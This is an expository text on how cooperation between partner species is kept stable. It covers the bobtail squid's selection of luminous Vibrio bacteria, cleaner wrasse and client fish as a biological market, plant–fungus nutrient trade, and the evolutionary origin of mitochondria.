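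Nyholm and McFall-Ngai (2021), in *A lasting symbiosis*, report that squid raised without their bacteria stay healthy in an aquarium, although nobody has observed such squid in the wild. The bacteria can also live without the squid, in open water or in the light organs of certain fish.

Each dawn, the squid expels 90 to 95% of its bacteria into the sea, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Shedding Light on the Vibrio-Squid Symbiosis*. The rest multiply during the day, and the light organ glows again by nightfall. If 5% remain, they need a little over four doublings to restore the population. The expelled bacteria can colonize squid that hatch on later nights. If a strain keeps its place in a squid, the squid therefore releases some of that strain's descendants every morning until it dies, at about nine months old in captivity.

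### Getting in

*V. fischeri* makes up less than 0.1% of the bacteria drifting in the squid's habitat. A newly hatched squid is about 2 millimetres long and draws seawater through its body to breathe. Cilia, tiny beating hairs on the light organ, steer bacteria-sized particles towards still water above six pores, three on each side.

Fragments of bacterial cell wall in the water trigger the organ to shed mucus containing antimicrobial compounds, which kill most other bacteria but not *V. fischeri*. It attaches to the cilia and forms clumps held together by a coat of sugar polymers, the most important of which is Syp. As few as five cells can start a successful colonization, according to *Insights into flagellar function and mechanism from the squid–vibrio symbiosis*. Most strains pause in the clump for two or three hours, while the squid responds to the bacteria by producing more antimicrobials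 and more of an enzyme that cuts chitin into chitobiose, a small sugar that attracts *V. fischeri*.

The bacteria follow the chitobiose through the pores and along narrow ducts, where they encounter oxidizing chemicals and hemocytes, immune cells that engulf bacteria. The ducts lead to six chambers called crypts, each behind a bottleneck just wide enough for bacteria to pass in single file. On average, one cell enters each crypt, however many bacteria are in the water. The bacteria reach the crypts after about 9 hours and begin to glow at about 12 hours.

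The bottleneck then tightens. According to *Bacterial Quorum-Sensing Regulation Induces Morphological Change in a Key Host Tissue*, this keeps out later arrivals and makes a crypt less likely to hold more than one strain. Relatedness within a crypt is therefore usually close to 1, so a dark strain seldom shares a crypt with a bright one.

These steps screen out most of the thousands of unsuitable bacteria in the sea, which cannot survive the mucus or follow the route, so the squid doesn't need a separate way to recognize each one. The steps test whether a bacterium can swim, make the right coat and withstand chemical attack, but not whether it will produce light.

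The squid could hardly test for light at this stage. *V. fischeri* controls its light by quorum sensing, in which each cell releases signal molecules and the light genes switch on when enough of these accumulate. The few cells at the entrance are too sparse to switch the genes on. A pea plant has the same difficulty, because its bacteria fix nitrogen only once they are inside a nodule.

Mandel, Wollenberg and colleagues (2009) found that a single regulatory gene, *rscS*, which switches on production of the Syp coat, was necessary and sufficient for North Pacific *V. fischeri* to colonize the squid efficiently. MJ11, a strain from the light organ of a fish, lacks the gene. It is at least 1,000 times brighter than the standard squid strain but colonizes squid poorly, whereas mutants that produce no light pass the entry conditions easily.

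### What the entrance selects for

In *Host-selected mutations converging on a global regulator*, Pankey, Foxall and colleagues (2017) examined how bacteria evolve when they have to get through these conditions repeatedly. They used five strains: the standard squid strain, one from another squid species, MJ11 from the fish, and two from plankton.

They exposed newly hatched squid to each strain overnight and then moved each squid to its own container. On the fourth day, they used the bacteria that a squid had just expelled to infect a new hatchling. They repeated this through 15 squid, so the bacteria went through 60 sharp reductions in population and roughly 290 to 360 generations. They continued a line only if its squid were glowing 48 hours after infection.

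The two strains that were worst at colonizing squid, MJ11 and a plankton strain from Hawaii, repeatedly gained mutations in the same gene, *binK*, which encodes a sensor protein that normally restrains production of the coat. Only five of the ten squid exposed to MJ11 passed bacteria on to a second squid. All five lines carried *binK* mutations, and by the third squid the mutants dominated. When the researchers grew MJ11 in laboratory culture with similar reductions in population, it gained no *binK* mutations and became no better at colonizing squid.

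The mutations had probably arisen before the bacteria met a squid. Pankey and colleagues estimated that up to 185 separate *binK* mutations could have occurred while the starting culture grew. The squid then favoured the rare bacteria that carried them. In a separate test, a mutant colonized several squid even when it made up only one in 10,000 of the bacteria in the water.

The mutants produced more of the coat, formed better clumps at the entrance and survived hydrogen peroxide more often. They also evaded the immune system. Hemocytes bound the original MJ11 about as readily as they bound a different species of *Vibrio*, but they bound the mutant no more readily than they bound the standard squid strain. When a mutant competed with its ancestor inside squid, its selection coefficient was 1.1 after 24 hours and 1.8 after 48. This coefficient measures relative growth, with 0 meaning no advantage,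 and values above 1 are rare in nature. The increase on the second day suggests that the mutation also helped the bacteria after they entered.

The same mutation raised the threshold for making light. In culture, the mutant produced about a tenth as much light and main quorum-sensing signal as its ancestor. The mutant was not a cheat, because its ancestor was far brighter than bacteria adapted to the squid. *Gimme shelter* notes that strains from this squid are usually too dim to see in culture, and that some mutations that increase light also make colonization less successful. The squid therefore does not simply keep the brightest bacteria.

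The experiment shows that a host's filter selects for whatever helps a bacterium pass it. The squid benefits from light, but much of the mutants' advantage came from a coat that protected them from the squid's defences. The change in light was a side effect of altering a gene that controls both traits, and it happened to make the bacteria more like the native strain. A *V. fischeri* strain that kept its coat but lost its light genes would still get through the entrance easily, much like the symbionts in Sharp and Foster's model that kept the monitored trait but stopped helping their hosts.

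The experiment cannot show whether the squid would have removed such a strain, because the researchers themselves discarded any line that did not glow.

### What happens to dark bacteria

In *Vibrio fischeri lux Genes Play an Important Role in Colonization and Development*, Visick, Foster and colleagues (2000) examined mutants with defective light genes. The mutants colonized young squid normally during the first 24 hours. By 48 hours, they were a quarter to a third as numerous as normal bacteria, according to *Impact and Influence of the Natural Vibrio-Squid Symbiosis in Understanding Bacterial–Animal Interactions*.

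Hatchlings live only four or five days without food, so following their bacteria for longer required a reliable way to rear the squid. Koch, Miyashiro and colleagues (2013), in *Features governing symbiont persistence in the squid–vibrio association*, developed one and tracked the bacteria for four weeks. They compared the standard bacterial strain from the squid with a dark mutant that lacked six genes for producing light but grew at the same rate.

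Both strains began with about 100,000 cells per squid. The bright population grew to about 1 million after a week and 10 million after four weeks. The dark population fell to 10% of its original size after a week and to less than 0.1% after four.

The researchers also gave squid equal numbers of both strains. The bright strain grew and the dark strain declined, as each had alone. By day 15, the average squid held 1.5 million bright bacteria and fewer than 10 dark ones.

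Starting from equal numbers on day 1, the ratio of bright to dark bacteria reached at least 150,000 to 1 in 14 days, which means it grew by an average factor of about 2.3 a day. The dark strain needed to fall behind by only about one and a quarter doublings a day to produce that ratio. Because the bacteria have to regrow after every dawn expulsion, a strain with a handicap of that size can disappear quickly.

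Koch and colleagues then tested whether a squid that had lost its first bacteria would accept new ones. They removed the bacteria with antibiotics on day 5 or day 10 and exposed the squid to bright bacteria two days later. The table shows how many squid were glowing 48 hours after this second exposure.

| First bacteria | Antibiotics on day 5 | Antibiotics on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
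| Bright | 0 of 10 | 0 of 29 |
| Dark | 4 of 5 | 19 of 20 |

Squid that had housed bright bacteria for at least five days could no longer take in new ones, even after losing the old ones. Squid that had housed only dark bacteria could usually still take in a better partner. The cilia that help recruit bacteria had shrunk similarly in both groups by day 7, so this does not explain the difference. The tightening of the bottleneck probably does not explain it either. According to *Lighting the way*, the tightening depends on two quorum-sensing genes rather than on light itself, and the dark mutant still had both. However, the dark populations were already shrinking, so these squid may have remained able to take in new bacteria because they held fewer, rather than because the bacteria they held were dark.

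Dark strains also exist in nature. In *Polyphyly of non-bioluminescent Vibrio fischeri sharing a lux-locus deletion*, Wollenberg, Preheim and colleagues (2012) examined more than 1,750 bacteria from the *Vibrio* family, collected in 2007 from an estuary north of Boston. About 70 were *V. fischeri*, nearly all of them dark. Adding the quorum-sensing signal or a chemical needed for the light reaction did not make them glow. Over 97% of the dark strains lacked the entire region of eight light genes.

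These strains were scattered across the *V. fischeri* family tree and did not all descend from a single dark ancestor, yet they shared an identical deletion. Wollenberg and colleagues think that natural selection favoured losing the light genes several times, possibly in the gut of a marine animal that nobody has sampled. Bacteria may do better without light where no host depends on it, because producing it uses a lot of energy. Earlier work found that mutants without the light genes could outgrow very bright strains in rich culture, and *Quorum Sensing Signal Synthesis May Represent a Selective Advantage* reports that other dark mutants have arisen in long-term laboratory cultures.

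Wollenberg and colleagues put two of the dark strains in competition with the standard squid strain inside the squid, and the standard strain was dominant by 48 to 72 hours. The dark strains also reached lower numbers when they were the only strain in a squid. This is weaker evidence than Koch and colleagues' experiment, because the dark strains came from a Massachusetts estuary and differ from Hawaiian strains in many ways besides light production.

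### Punishment or a harder life?

Partner-fidelity feedback cannot easily explain why dark bacteria disappear. In an aquarium without predators, a squid that produces no light suffers no obvious harm that it could pass on to its bacteria. Dark strains also declined when they shared a squid with bright strains, which thrived.

The decline does not look like a conditional sanction either. Peas treat a mediocre strain more harshly when a better one is available, but the squid's dark bacteria declined at the same rate with or without bright competitors. If the squid does sanction them, it seems to apply a fixed standard, which makes sense for a host that gains nothing from a completely dark strain and can look for a replacement. Experiments with dim strains would better test whether the squid compares its partners.

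Some researchers have little doubt that the squid responds to bacteria that don't glow. The biologist Michele Nishiguchi told the American Society for Microbiology, "The squid knows that they're dark and spits them out." The squid's tissues respond to the bacteria's light. *Quorum Sensing in the Squid-Vibrio Symbiosis* describes this light as the second most important signal for changing gene activity in the light organ, after the presence of the bacteria themselves. The cells lining the crypts also don't swell as they normally do when the bacteria are dark mutants. Koch and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the squid may perceive its bacteria's light directly.

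They also argue that the squid must act on individual bacteria rather than on whole crypts. They expected about one crypt in six to contain both strains. If the squid restricted growth only in crypts where all the bacteria were dark, the dark bacteria in the mixed crypt should have survived. These would have made up about 8% of the total (half the bacteria in one of six crypts), yet more than 99.9% of the dark bacteria disappeared.

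That result shows that bright neighbours do not protect a dark bacterium, but it does not show that the squid singles the dark one out. A dark cell might grow more slowly in the light organ whatever its neighbours do, and oxygen could be the reason. The light reaction uses oxygen, and the squid attacks bacteria with oxidizing chemicals. If making light reduces the damage inside the cell that makes it, a dark cell would suffer more even in a crypt it shares with bright ones. The light organ would then be a harsh environment that happens to favour useful bacteria, and the squid would not be responding to the bacteria that fail to make light.

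Visick, Stabb and Ruby (2021), in a companion review also called *A lasting symbiosis*, note that the early decline seems limited to the largest crypts, perhaps because the light genes switch on later in the smaller ones. This timing fits either explanation, since both predict that dark bacteria would begin to decline when normal ones started to glow. The review concludes that the mechanism remains unknown. *Nocturnal Acidification* argues that the squid is probably not killing more of the dark bacteria, because it expels similar numbers of both kinds at dawn. The remaining possible causes are that the dark bacteria grow more slowly or that the squid expels a larger share of them.

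A useful experiment would separate the effect of the light from that of the chemical reaction that makes it. Researchers could shine light of the right colour and strength into the light organs of squid that hold only dark mutants. If the squid responds to darkness, the mutants should persist. If the mutants decline anyway, the reaction itself probably protects the bacteria.

The answer would also indicate how a cheating bacterium might avoid sanctions. If the squid detects light, a bacterium could save energy by glowing just brightly enough to satisfy it. If the light-producing reaction protects the bacterium, a mutant with another way to cope with the oxidizing chemicals could stop glowing and still remain in the squid.

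## Cleaner fish and root fungi: partners that can leave

A rhizobium in a root nodule cannot move to another plant when its host cuts off the sugar. Cleaner fish and their clients live apart and meet only briefly, so a client can often leave a bad cleaner for another. Root fungi stay attached to plants, but a fungus may trade with several plants at once, and a plant with several fungi.

### Which clients get bitten

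The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* is a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin, gills and mouths of other fish, called clients. The clients come to its cleaning station, a territory of a few cubic metres. Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*, report that a cleaner may have more than 2,000 interactions a day, eat about 1,200 parasites and reduce the density of parasites on its clients by a factor of four or five.

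Cleaners prefer to eat the mucus that protects a client's skin. In one laboratory test, most cleaners scraped mucus from an anaesthetized surgeonfish that had no parasites, even though they could eat prawns instead. A conscious client jolts when a cleaner bites it, so researchers count jolts to estimate how often cleaners take mucus.

In *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics*, Bshary and Noë disagree about what to call these bites. Bshary calls every bite cheating, because it benefits the cleaner and harms the client. Noë thinks a cleaner that takes some mucus may only be trying to get as much as it can for its work. If cheating means giving less than other partners do, a cleaner that bites no more than its neighbours isn't cheating, though the client still has a reason to resist the bite.

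Clients differ in how they can resist a cleaner that cheats. About 15% of client species hunt fish of the cleaner's size and could eat it. Among the rest, choosy clients can switch between several cleaning stations, while resident clients can reach only one. A resident can chase the cleaner but has to return to it afterwards.

In field observations in the Egyptian Red Sea, cleaners hardly ever bit predators. Predators jolted a median of 0 times per 100 seconds, whether or not they could visit another station, while clients in general jolted about 5 times. Among harmless clients, choosy clients jolted less on average than residents, but small residents jolted most, and the difference was no longer significant when Bshary compared species of similar size. Having somewhere else to go did not by itself protect a client better than chasing did.

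The predators' advantage seems to come from the threat of eating the cleaner, which they rarely carry out. In hundreds of observations, Bshary never saw a predator try to eat a cleaner during an inspection.

### What leaving and chasing do

Bshary and a colleague followed individual long-nosed parrotfish, a choosy species, for up to two hours. After an inspection that ended without conflict, the parrotfish returned to the same station for their next inspection 65% of the time. After a cleaner bit them, they went to a different station about 90% of the time.

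Resident clients chased the cleaner after more than 60% of bites. The chase ended the interaction in 95% of 195 cases, so the client also lost the rest of its cleaning. When the same two fish met again, usually a few minutes later, the cleaner bit much less. The median across 36 client species was 0 jolts, the sign of a bite, per 100 seconds.

A cleaner that has just been feeding might bite less for other reasons, such as being less hungry. To test the effect of the clients' responses directly, Bshary and Grutter (2005) gave 24 wild-caught cleaners plastic plates in place of clients (*Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*). Each plate held seven pieces of prawn and seven pieces of a prawn and fish-flake mixture that the cleaners liked less. Initially, 91% of the first seven items the cleaners ate were prawn.

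The researchers then trained the cleaners in three groups of eight. In one group, the experimenter made the plate "flee" when a cleaner ate prawn, removing it for a minute after the first piece and for two hours after the second. In another, the experimenter chased the cleaner with the plate for a second or two. In the control group, the experimenter did nothing.

After six training rounds, every cleaner received a plate that did not react. The control group, which had eaten 92% prawn before training, now ate 100%. All eight cleaners in the chased group ate less prawn than before training, as did seven of the eight whose plate had fled. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of chasing, because the chasing plate also disappeared after the second piece of prawn. On the reef, too, a chase nearly always ends the interaction.

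A chased cleaner changes its behaviour within minutes, unlike the bacteria in a starved nodule. The resident that chased it can therefore benefit at its next visit, even if the chase doesn't affect how many young the cleaner produces.

Residents also chase cleaners that have not yet bitten them. When Bshary moved cleaners 200 to 400 metres along the coast, residents at the new site chased them without apparent reason in a median of 26% of interactions and fled from them in 16%. The newcomers did not bite, and in about 80% of encounters they spent the whole time stroking the resident with their fins, which calms clients but leaves the cleaner no time to eat. Choosy clients treated the newcomers normally from the start and received normal service. Bshary and Noë propose that residents have to show that they can punish, while choosy clients can try another cleaner.

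### Cleaning as a market

Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed biological market theory in the 1990s to explain how partners form and how they divide the gains. In its basic form, the theory assumes that two classes of traders exchange goods or services to their mutual benefit, without force or theft. The two classes have conflicting interests over the rate of exchange, and members of each compete for the partners in the other who offer the best rate. Better partners should therefore get better deals, and traders should get more in return for a service when it becomes scarce.

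Whether a client can go elsewhere predicts very well which client a cleaner serves first. A choosy client may leave if it has to wait, while a resident will still be there later. When a resident and a choosy client invited inspection at the same moment, cleaners went to the choosy client in 65 of 66 cases. They also left a resident to attend to a choosy client 51 times, and did the reverse only once. The choosy client was the smaller of the two on 33 of these occasions, so the cleaners were not just picking the larger fish. Parrotfish that a cleaner ignored had a median return rate of 0%, compared with 60% for those it had inspected.

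A laboratory version removed any difference in the food by giving cleaners two plates with equal amounts of prawn. The experimenter took one plate away if the cleaner ate from the other first. By the last trials, cleaners started with the removable plate in a median of 80% of cases, and so got to eat from both.

Some clients also judge a cleaner before they approach it. Onlookers almost always invited inspection after seeing an interaction go well, but did so in a median of 15% of cases after seeing one go badly. In 15 of 16 client species, cleaners bit their current client less when a larger number of choosy clients were nearby. The number of resident onlookers had no significant effect.

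The theory predicts bites less well. Predators get better service than their market position would suggest, and residents make up for their weak position by chasing the cleaner. Valuable clients may even be bitten more, since clients with more nutritious mucus jolt more often, although many of them could visit other cleaners. Cleaners might compensate these clients with shorter waits or more stroking, but nobody has tested this.

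### When leaving is enough

Most clients cannot retaliate in kind, because they have nothing to gain by exploiting a cleaner. Johnstone and Bshary (2002), in *From parasitism to mutualism*, modelled whether such a client can protect itself just by ending the interaction. Doing so does not require the client to punish the cleaner, remember it or meet it again.

Let *x* be how heavily the cleaner exploits the client, and *t* how long the client stays. Cleaning gives each side a benefit of 1 − exp(−*t*/*k*), which rises quickly and then levels off as the parasites run out. A larger *k* means they run out more slowly. Exploitation subtracts *xt* from the client's benefit and adds *cxt* to the cleaner's, where *c* is the temptation to cheat.

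The client stays until a further moment of cleaning is worth less than the harm from biting, which happens when exp(−*t*/*k*)/*k* has fallen to *x*. A cleaner that bites more therefore has less time with the client. For a single meeting, the cleaner does best when

*x* = exp(−1 − 1/*c*)/*k*, and the client then stays for *t* = *k*(1 + 1/*c*).

With *k* = 1 and *c* = 1, the client stays for 2 units of time and gains 0.59, while the cleaner gains 1.14. Each would have gained close to 1 if the cleaner had never bitten. Raising the temptation to *c* = 2 shortens the visit to 1.5 and reduces the client's gain to 0.44. However large *c* becomes, the client's gain never falls below about 0.26, so leaving keeps the relationship worthwhile for the client even though it does not stop the exploitation.

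This protection depends on the client controlling when the visit ends. Johnstone and Bshary, in *Mutualism, market effects and partner control*, represent that control with a number *s*, from 0 (the client leaves whenever it likes) to 1 (the cleaner decides). The visit continues until the client's loss from each further moment exceeds *s*/(1 − *s*) times the cleaner's gain. In the single meeting with *c* = 1, the client's gain falls to 0.11 at *s* = 0.25. It becomes a loss at about 0.28, so the relationship turns parasitic well before *s* reaches 0.5, where the client cannot escape at all.

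The cleaner must also lose something when the client leaves, and it loses little if another client is always waiting. Johnstone and Bshary's later model therefore includes the time each side needs to find a new partner. In the model, clients tolerate more exploitation when cleaners are scarce, and cleaners exploit them more. If clients are scarce and the temptation to exploit them is low enough, cleaners do best not to exploit them at all.

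The threat of leaving also grows during a visit. Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, reasoned that a client with few parasites left has little reason to tolerate another bite. Their model predicts that cleaners should bite less as a visit goes on, even if the two fish never meet again. In 61 filmed interactions with at least two jolts, the time between the first and second jolt was about 38% longer than before the first. For *L. bicolor*, a related cleaner that roams and so has less reason to expect the same client back, the increase was about 89%. Captive cleaners of both species ate more of the less attractive food before their second piece of prawn than before their first. People in repeated games with a known end tend instead to cooperate less as the end approaches.

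### Trade between plants and fungi

Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi grow into the roots of most land plants and extend fine threads into the soil. They supply the plant with phosphorus and other nutrients and receive sugars and fats in return. Kiers and van der Heijden (2006), in *Mutualistic Stability in the Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis*, estimate that a plant gives the fungi 5 to 20% of the carbon it fixes. They explain that cheating fungi should be hard to control because a plant typically hosts three to ten types of fungus, and a fungus that one plant cuts off may still get carbon from another. Plants can also exploit the exchange. About 400 plant species without chlorophyll live by taking carbon and nutrients from fungal networks that other plants feed.

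Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues (2011), in *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*, tested whether plants and fungi each favour their better partners. Discover's *The world's biggest market (and it's underground)* describes how they grew barrel medick in carbon dioxide containing a heavier form of carbon, which let them trace the plant's sugars into three closely related species of fungus. The plant sent more carbon to the species that supplied the most nutrients, even when the fungi shared a single root.

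As in the argon experiments on soybeans, the team also varied what partners of the same species could supply, giving one fungus plenty of phosphorus and another none. The roots again sent more carbon to the fungus with phosphorus.

The researchers then reversed the test, using dishes with three compartments. MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* explains that they connected a fungus to two root cultures, one given labelled sucrose and the other no extra sucrose. The fungus transferred more phosphorus to the root with more sugar. Kiers and colleagues concluded that control runs in both directions and that the symbiont cannot be "enslaved".

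Plants, however, have better outside options than fungi. *Plant choice between arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal species* points out that these fungi get all their carbon from plants, whereas a plant can take up some phosphorus through its own roots. A fungus can do without a particular plant only if it has another, so its bargaining power should be weakest when it is connected to just one.

### Are two-way rewards general?

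The 2011 results challenged the idea that the plant controls the partnership. The ecologist Alastair Fitter, who was not involved in the study, told The Scientist that this "widely accepted view" was wrong. But the experiments used only one plant species and three related fungi, and some used root cultures without leaves. It is less clear how often the same rules apply in a field.

Other results fit poorly with the idea that fungi always reward the plant that gives them the most carbon. Walder and colleagues grew flax and sorghum on a shared fungal network. The sorghum supplied much of the carbon, but the flax received up to 94% of the nitrogen and phosphorus that the network delivered. The sorghum's growth hardly suffered, though, so it may have been giving away carbon it had little use for.

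Kiers and van der Heijden had considered this kind of surplus exchange in 2006. A plant short of phosphorus cannot use all its carbon for growth, so it loses little by giving some to a fungus. They thought that such exchange probably promotes cooperation, but that one or both partners must use sanctions to enforce it, because natural selection would still favour a fungus that took more and gave less. The surplus also depends on growing conditions, and the clearest cases of fungi harming plants come from places where soil nutrients are plentiful or light is poor.

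The observed rewards might also arise without any special means of comparing partners. A fungus that receives more carbon at one root can grow more there, and a larger fungus can deliver more phosphorus. The dispute over sanctions in legumes is similar. Comparison and growth would both favour the more generous partner, but growth without comparison would also favour a fungus that was just good at extracting carbon.

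A fungus may influence the exchange rate as well as choose its plant partners. *Mycorrhizal fungi control phosphorus value in trade symbiosis with host roots* reports such an effect when resources suddenly become scarce or abundant. Bshary and Noë's review cites evidence that these fungi change the supply of nitrogen by storing it out of the plant's reach, so a partner can withhold resources even in a market with several buyers and sellers.

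### Where choice stops working

Partner choice keeps a partner cooperative only if the chooser has alternatives, can tell a good partner from a bad one, and loses little by leaving. Some choosy fish visit cleaners as part of a large school, and would have to leave the school to get away from a bad cleaner. They jolt about 20 times per 100 seconds, compared with about 5 for members of the same species that come alone. Clients with many parasites also tolerate more biting, because they have more to lose by leaving.

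Some clients swim too slowly to escape a cleaner. Bshary and Noë describe one such pufferfish that jolted at almost every touch from an adult cleaner. These pufferfish avoid adult cleaners, which may be only parasites to them. *L. bicolor*, which roams and can approach clients that have not sought it out, bites more than *L. dimidiatus*. *L. bicolor* gives better service in the core of its range, where local clients can more easily seek it out or avoid it.

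Telling partners apart is easier for fish than for plants. A client fish feels a bite at once, but a plant can judge fungi and rhizobia only after they have entered the root. The 2011 experiment suggests that a plant can then distinguish between fungi within one root, though peas apparently cannot distinguish between two strains of bacteria in one nodule.

The number of alternative partners can also change. At Lizard Island on the Great Barrier Reef, environmental disturbances greatly reduced the number of fish. Triki (2019), in *The cognitive ecology of the cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus*, found that cleaners from sites where cleaners had become scarce were worse at eating first from the plate that would otherwise be removed. They had few competitors nearby, so they had probably lost fewer clients to other stations. But large clients had also become scarce at these sites, so a simple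 change in the ratio of cleaners to clients cannot explain the result.

In a more direct test, Triki and colleagues removed almost half the cleaners from a reef. They expected the remaining cleaners to bite more and stroke less, but neither changed. Bshary and Noë suggest that opposing effects cancelled out. Well-fed cleaners can be fussy and eat mucus, but they also gain less from a bite that might provoke a chase. Their clients were cleaned less often and so probably carried more parasites, which made honest feeding easier.

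However, the cleaners spent more of their interactions on choosy clients and largely ignored the residents. This may be partly because choosy clients tend to be larger and carry more food. The residents had no other station to visit, and a client that gets less cleaning is likely to carry more parasites and become more anaemic, even if the cleaner never bites it.

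## Mitochondria: from bacterium to organelle

Mitochondria cannot leave their hosts, unlike cleaner fish, which part from their clients after every meeting, or rhizobia, which can return to the soil when their nodule dies. They are compartments inside the cells of almost all eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), and they use oxygen to make ATP, the cell's energy carrier. Their ancestors were bacteria, but a mitochondrion now relies on the surrounding cell for nearly all its proteins and for the machinery that divides it.

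### What biologists agree on

In 1967, the biologist Lynn Margulis argued that mitochondria evolved from bacteria living inside another cell. Gene comparisons confirmed this by the early 1980s. Mitochondria still carry a little DNA, which places their ancestor in or near the alphaproteobacteria, a large group that includes rhizobia. According to *The Origin and Diversification of Mitochondria* (Roger, Muñoz-Gómez and Kamikawa, 2017), the host was a relative of the Asgard archaea. Archaea are single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but form a separate branch of life. All known eukaryotes, including the few that have since lost their mitochondria, descend from an ancestor that had them.

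Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, estimated that the host's lineage split from other known archaea about 3 billion years ago and that the symbiosis was probably under way by about 2.2 billion years ago. They dated the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes to between 1.8 and 1.67 billion years ago. No intermediate forms survive from the roughly 400 million years between the symbiosis and that ancestor, so biologists have to infer the steps from genes.

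The bacterium contributed fewer genes than its importance might suggest. In *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026) attributed most core eukaryotic genes of identifiable origin to Asgard archaea. The genes from alphaproteobacteria mostly concern the mitochondrion. In *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis*, Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues (2026) traced about 4% of the ancestral eukaryote's protein families to alphaproteobacteria, 3.3% to Asgard archaea and about 6% to two other groups of bacteria.

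The Asgard share is much lower in the second study partly because that study counts all the ancestor's protein families, a third of which have no detectable relatives outside eukaryotes, and assigns an origin only when the evidence is strong. Bernabeu and colleagues also use branch lengths in gene trees to estimate when genes arrived, and infer that some bacterial genes arrived before the mitochondrion. Tobiasson's team doubts this method because it gives widely different ages for genes that presumably arrived together with the mitochondrion.

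### Trade, prey, captive or parasite

The two cells may have traded before one lived inside the other. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) outlines the hydrogen hypothesis of 1998, in which the host lived on hydrogen that the bacterium released as waste.

Living Asgard archaea offer some support for the idea that the partnership began with trade. *Isolation of an archaeon at the prokaryote–eukaryote interface* describes a laboratory strain that breaks down amino acids, releases hydrogen and depends on other microbes. The genomes of its relatives suggest that this way of life is common in the group. But these archaea supply hydrogen, whereas the host in the 1998 hypothesis consumes it. *Inference and reconstruction of the heimdallarchaeial ancestry of eukaryotes* concludes that the archaeal ancestor of eukaryotes also fed on organic matter, by fermentation. *ATP requirements for growth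 reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* objects that such a host would have competed with its bacterium for food, and cites evidence that the host's lineage once lived on hydrogen.

Trade in waste also resists cheating. *Eco-evolutionary modelling of microbial syntrophy indicates the robustness of cross-feeding over cross-facilitation* describes a model in which two microbes each consume waste that would otherwise slow the other's growth. In the model, these cooperative pairs eventually prevail over selfish mutants, but partners that instead help each other feed by releasing enzymes that take resources to make eventually lose out to cheats.

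Alternatively, the bacterium may have been prey that the host swallowed but failed to digest. Kay and colleagues found that the host probably had an internal skeleton, a nucleus and much of the machinery for engulfing other cells before it acquired mitochondria. One of the genes needed for engulfing arose 2.9 to 2.5 billion years ago. The host may therefore have been able to swallow the bacterium, but this doesn't show that it did, and Kay and colleagues consider their results compatible with trade. A reply to their paper, *Eukaryogenesis*, argues that it is hard to explain how a predator became a trading partner, and that eukaryotic genes for processing carbon still show signs of an ancestral trade.

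A host could also have kept the bacterium captive and harvested what it produced, whether or not the bacterium benefited. Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2015), in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, studied a present-day example, a single-celled host that keeps algae inside it. As the light increased, the partnership became better for the host and worse for the algae. This shows captivity can work without mutual benefit, although this host is a modern eukaryote that can already engulf cells.

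The parasite hypothesis reverses the roles, with the bacterium invading the host to steal energy. The best evidence for it is family trees that place mitochondria beside or within the Rickettsiales, bacteria that all live inside other cells. Many of them have a transporter that takes ATP from the host. If the ancestor of mitochondria resembled them, it had about 1,200 genes and a similar transporter, according to *Endosymbiosis*.

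Placing mitochondria within the Rickettsiales may be an error, because both have lost many genes and evolved quickly, which can make unrelated lineages look like close relatives. Kay and colleagues instead place mitochondria beside the main alphaproteobacterial group. If they are right, the bacterium that became the mitochondrion was more likely free-living, though it could still have been an occasional parasite.

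Parasites can become indispensable to their hosts. In a laboratory culture of amoebae in the 1960s, invading bacteria at first made their hosts grow poorly, but within a few years the amoebae could not live without them. In *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, Sullivan (2017) calls such relationships addictive because the symbiont creates a need that the host did not have before.

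In *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, Zachar and Boza (2020) warn against inferring the origin of mitochondria from today's cooperation, since the harms and benefits to each partner could have changed over millions of years. They favour an exploitative beginning, partly because nobody has found a case of trade between microbes leading one to live inside the other. That is weak evidence against trade, because nobody has found a living archaeon with bacteria inside it either. The parasitism and engulfment hypotheses also overlap, since many parasites infect a host that eats them. The evidence for a complex host has made engulfment more plausible, but it does not show which partner benefited at first.

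### How control moved to the host

The order of the steps is uncertain, and some of them overlapped for millions of years. Each took something different from the bacterium.

The bacterial ancestor of mitochondria lost the ability to live alone as it lost genes. A bacterium that lives only inside other cells no longer needs genes for finding food outside, and it can lose any gene whose function the host provides. Its populations are also small, so slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance. The table shows the extent of the loss, using figures from Roger and colleagues and from Sloan, Warren and colleagues' *Cytonuclear integration and coevolution* (2018).

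| Genome | Genes |
|---|---|
| Common ancestor of alphaproteobacteria | about 3,000 |
| Mitochondrion of the last common ancestor of eukaryotes | 69 for proteins |
| Mitochondrion of *Andalucia godoyi*, a single-celled eukaryote | 66 for proteins |
| Mitochondrion of most animals | 13 for proteins |
| Mitochondrion of *Chromera velia*, an alga | 2 for proteins |

The host also acquired many of the bacterium's genes. When a mitochondrion breaks down, its DNA can leak out and end up in the chromosomes in the nucleus, probably when the cell repairs breaks in them. Most of these insertions do nothing. To work, the new copy of a gene needs the control sequences that the nucleus uses, and usually a tag that directs its protein back to the mitochondrion. The mitochondrion can then lose the original. This can take tens of millions of years, with working copies in both places for much of that time.

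When genes moved from the bacterium to the host's nucleus, the bacterium lost control of their variation. A mutation in a mitochondrial gene can spread by helping one mitochondrion outcompete others in the same cell. Once the gene is in the nucleus, a mutation in it gives no mitochondrion an advantage over its neighbours and usually spreads only if it helps the whole organism.

Genes may have moved to the nucleus mainly because they had few opportunities to move the other way. A cell has many copies of mitochondrial DNA and can survive the breakdown of a few mitochondria, but it cannot survive the loss of its only nucleus. Each completed transfer is hard to reverse, so transfers accumulate. Control could therefore have shifted to the nucleus even if this did not initially benefit the host.

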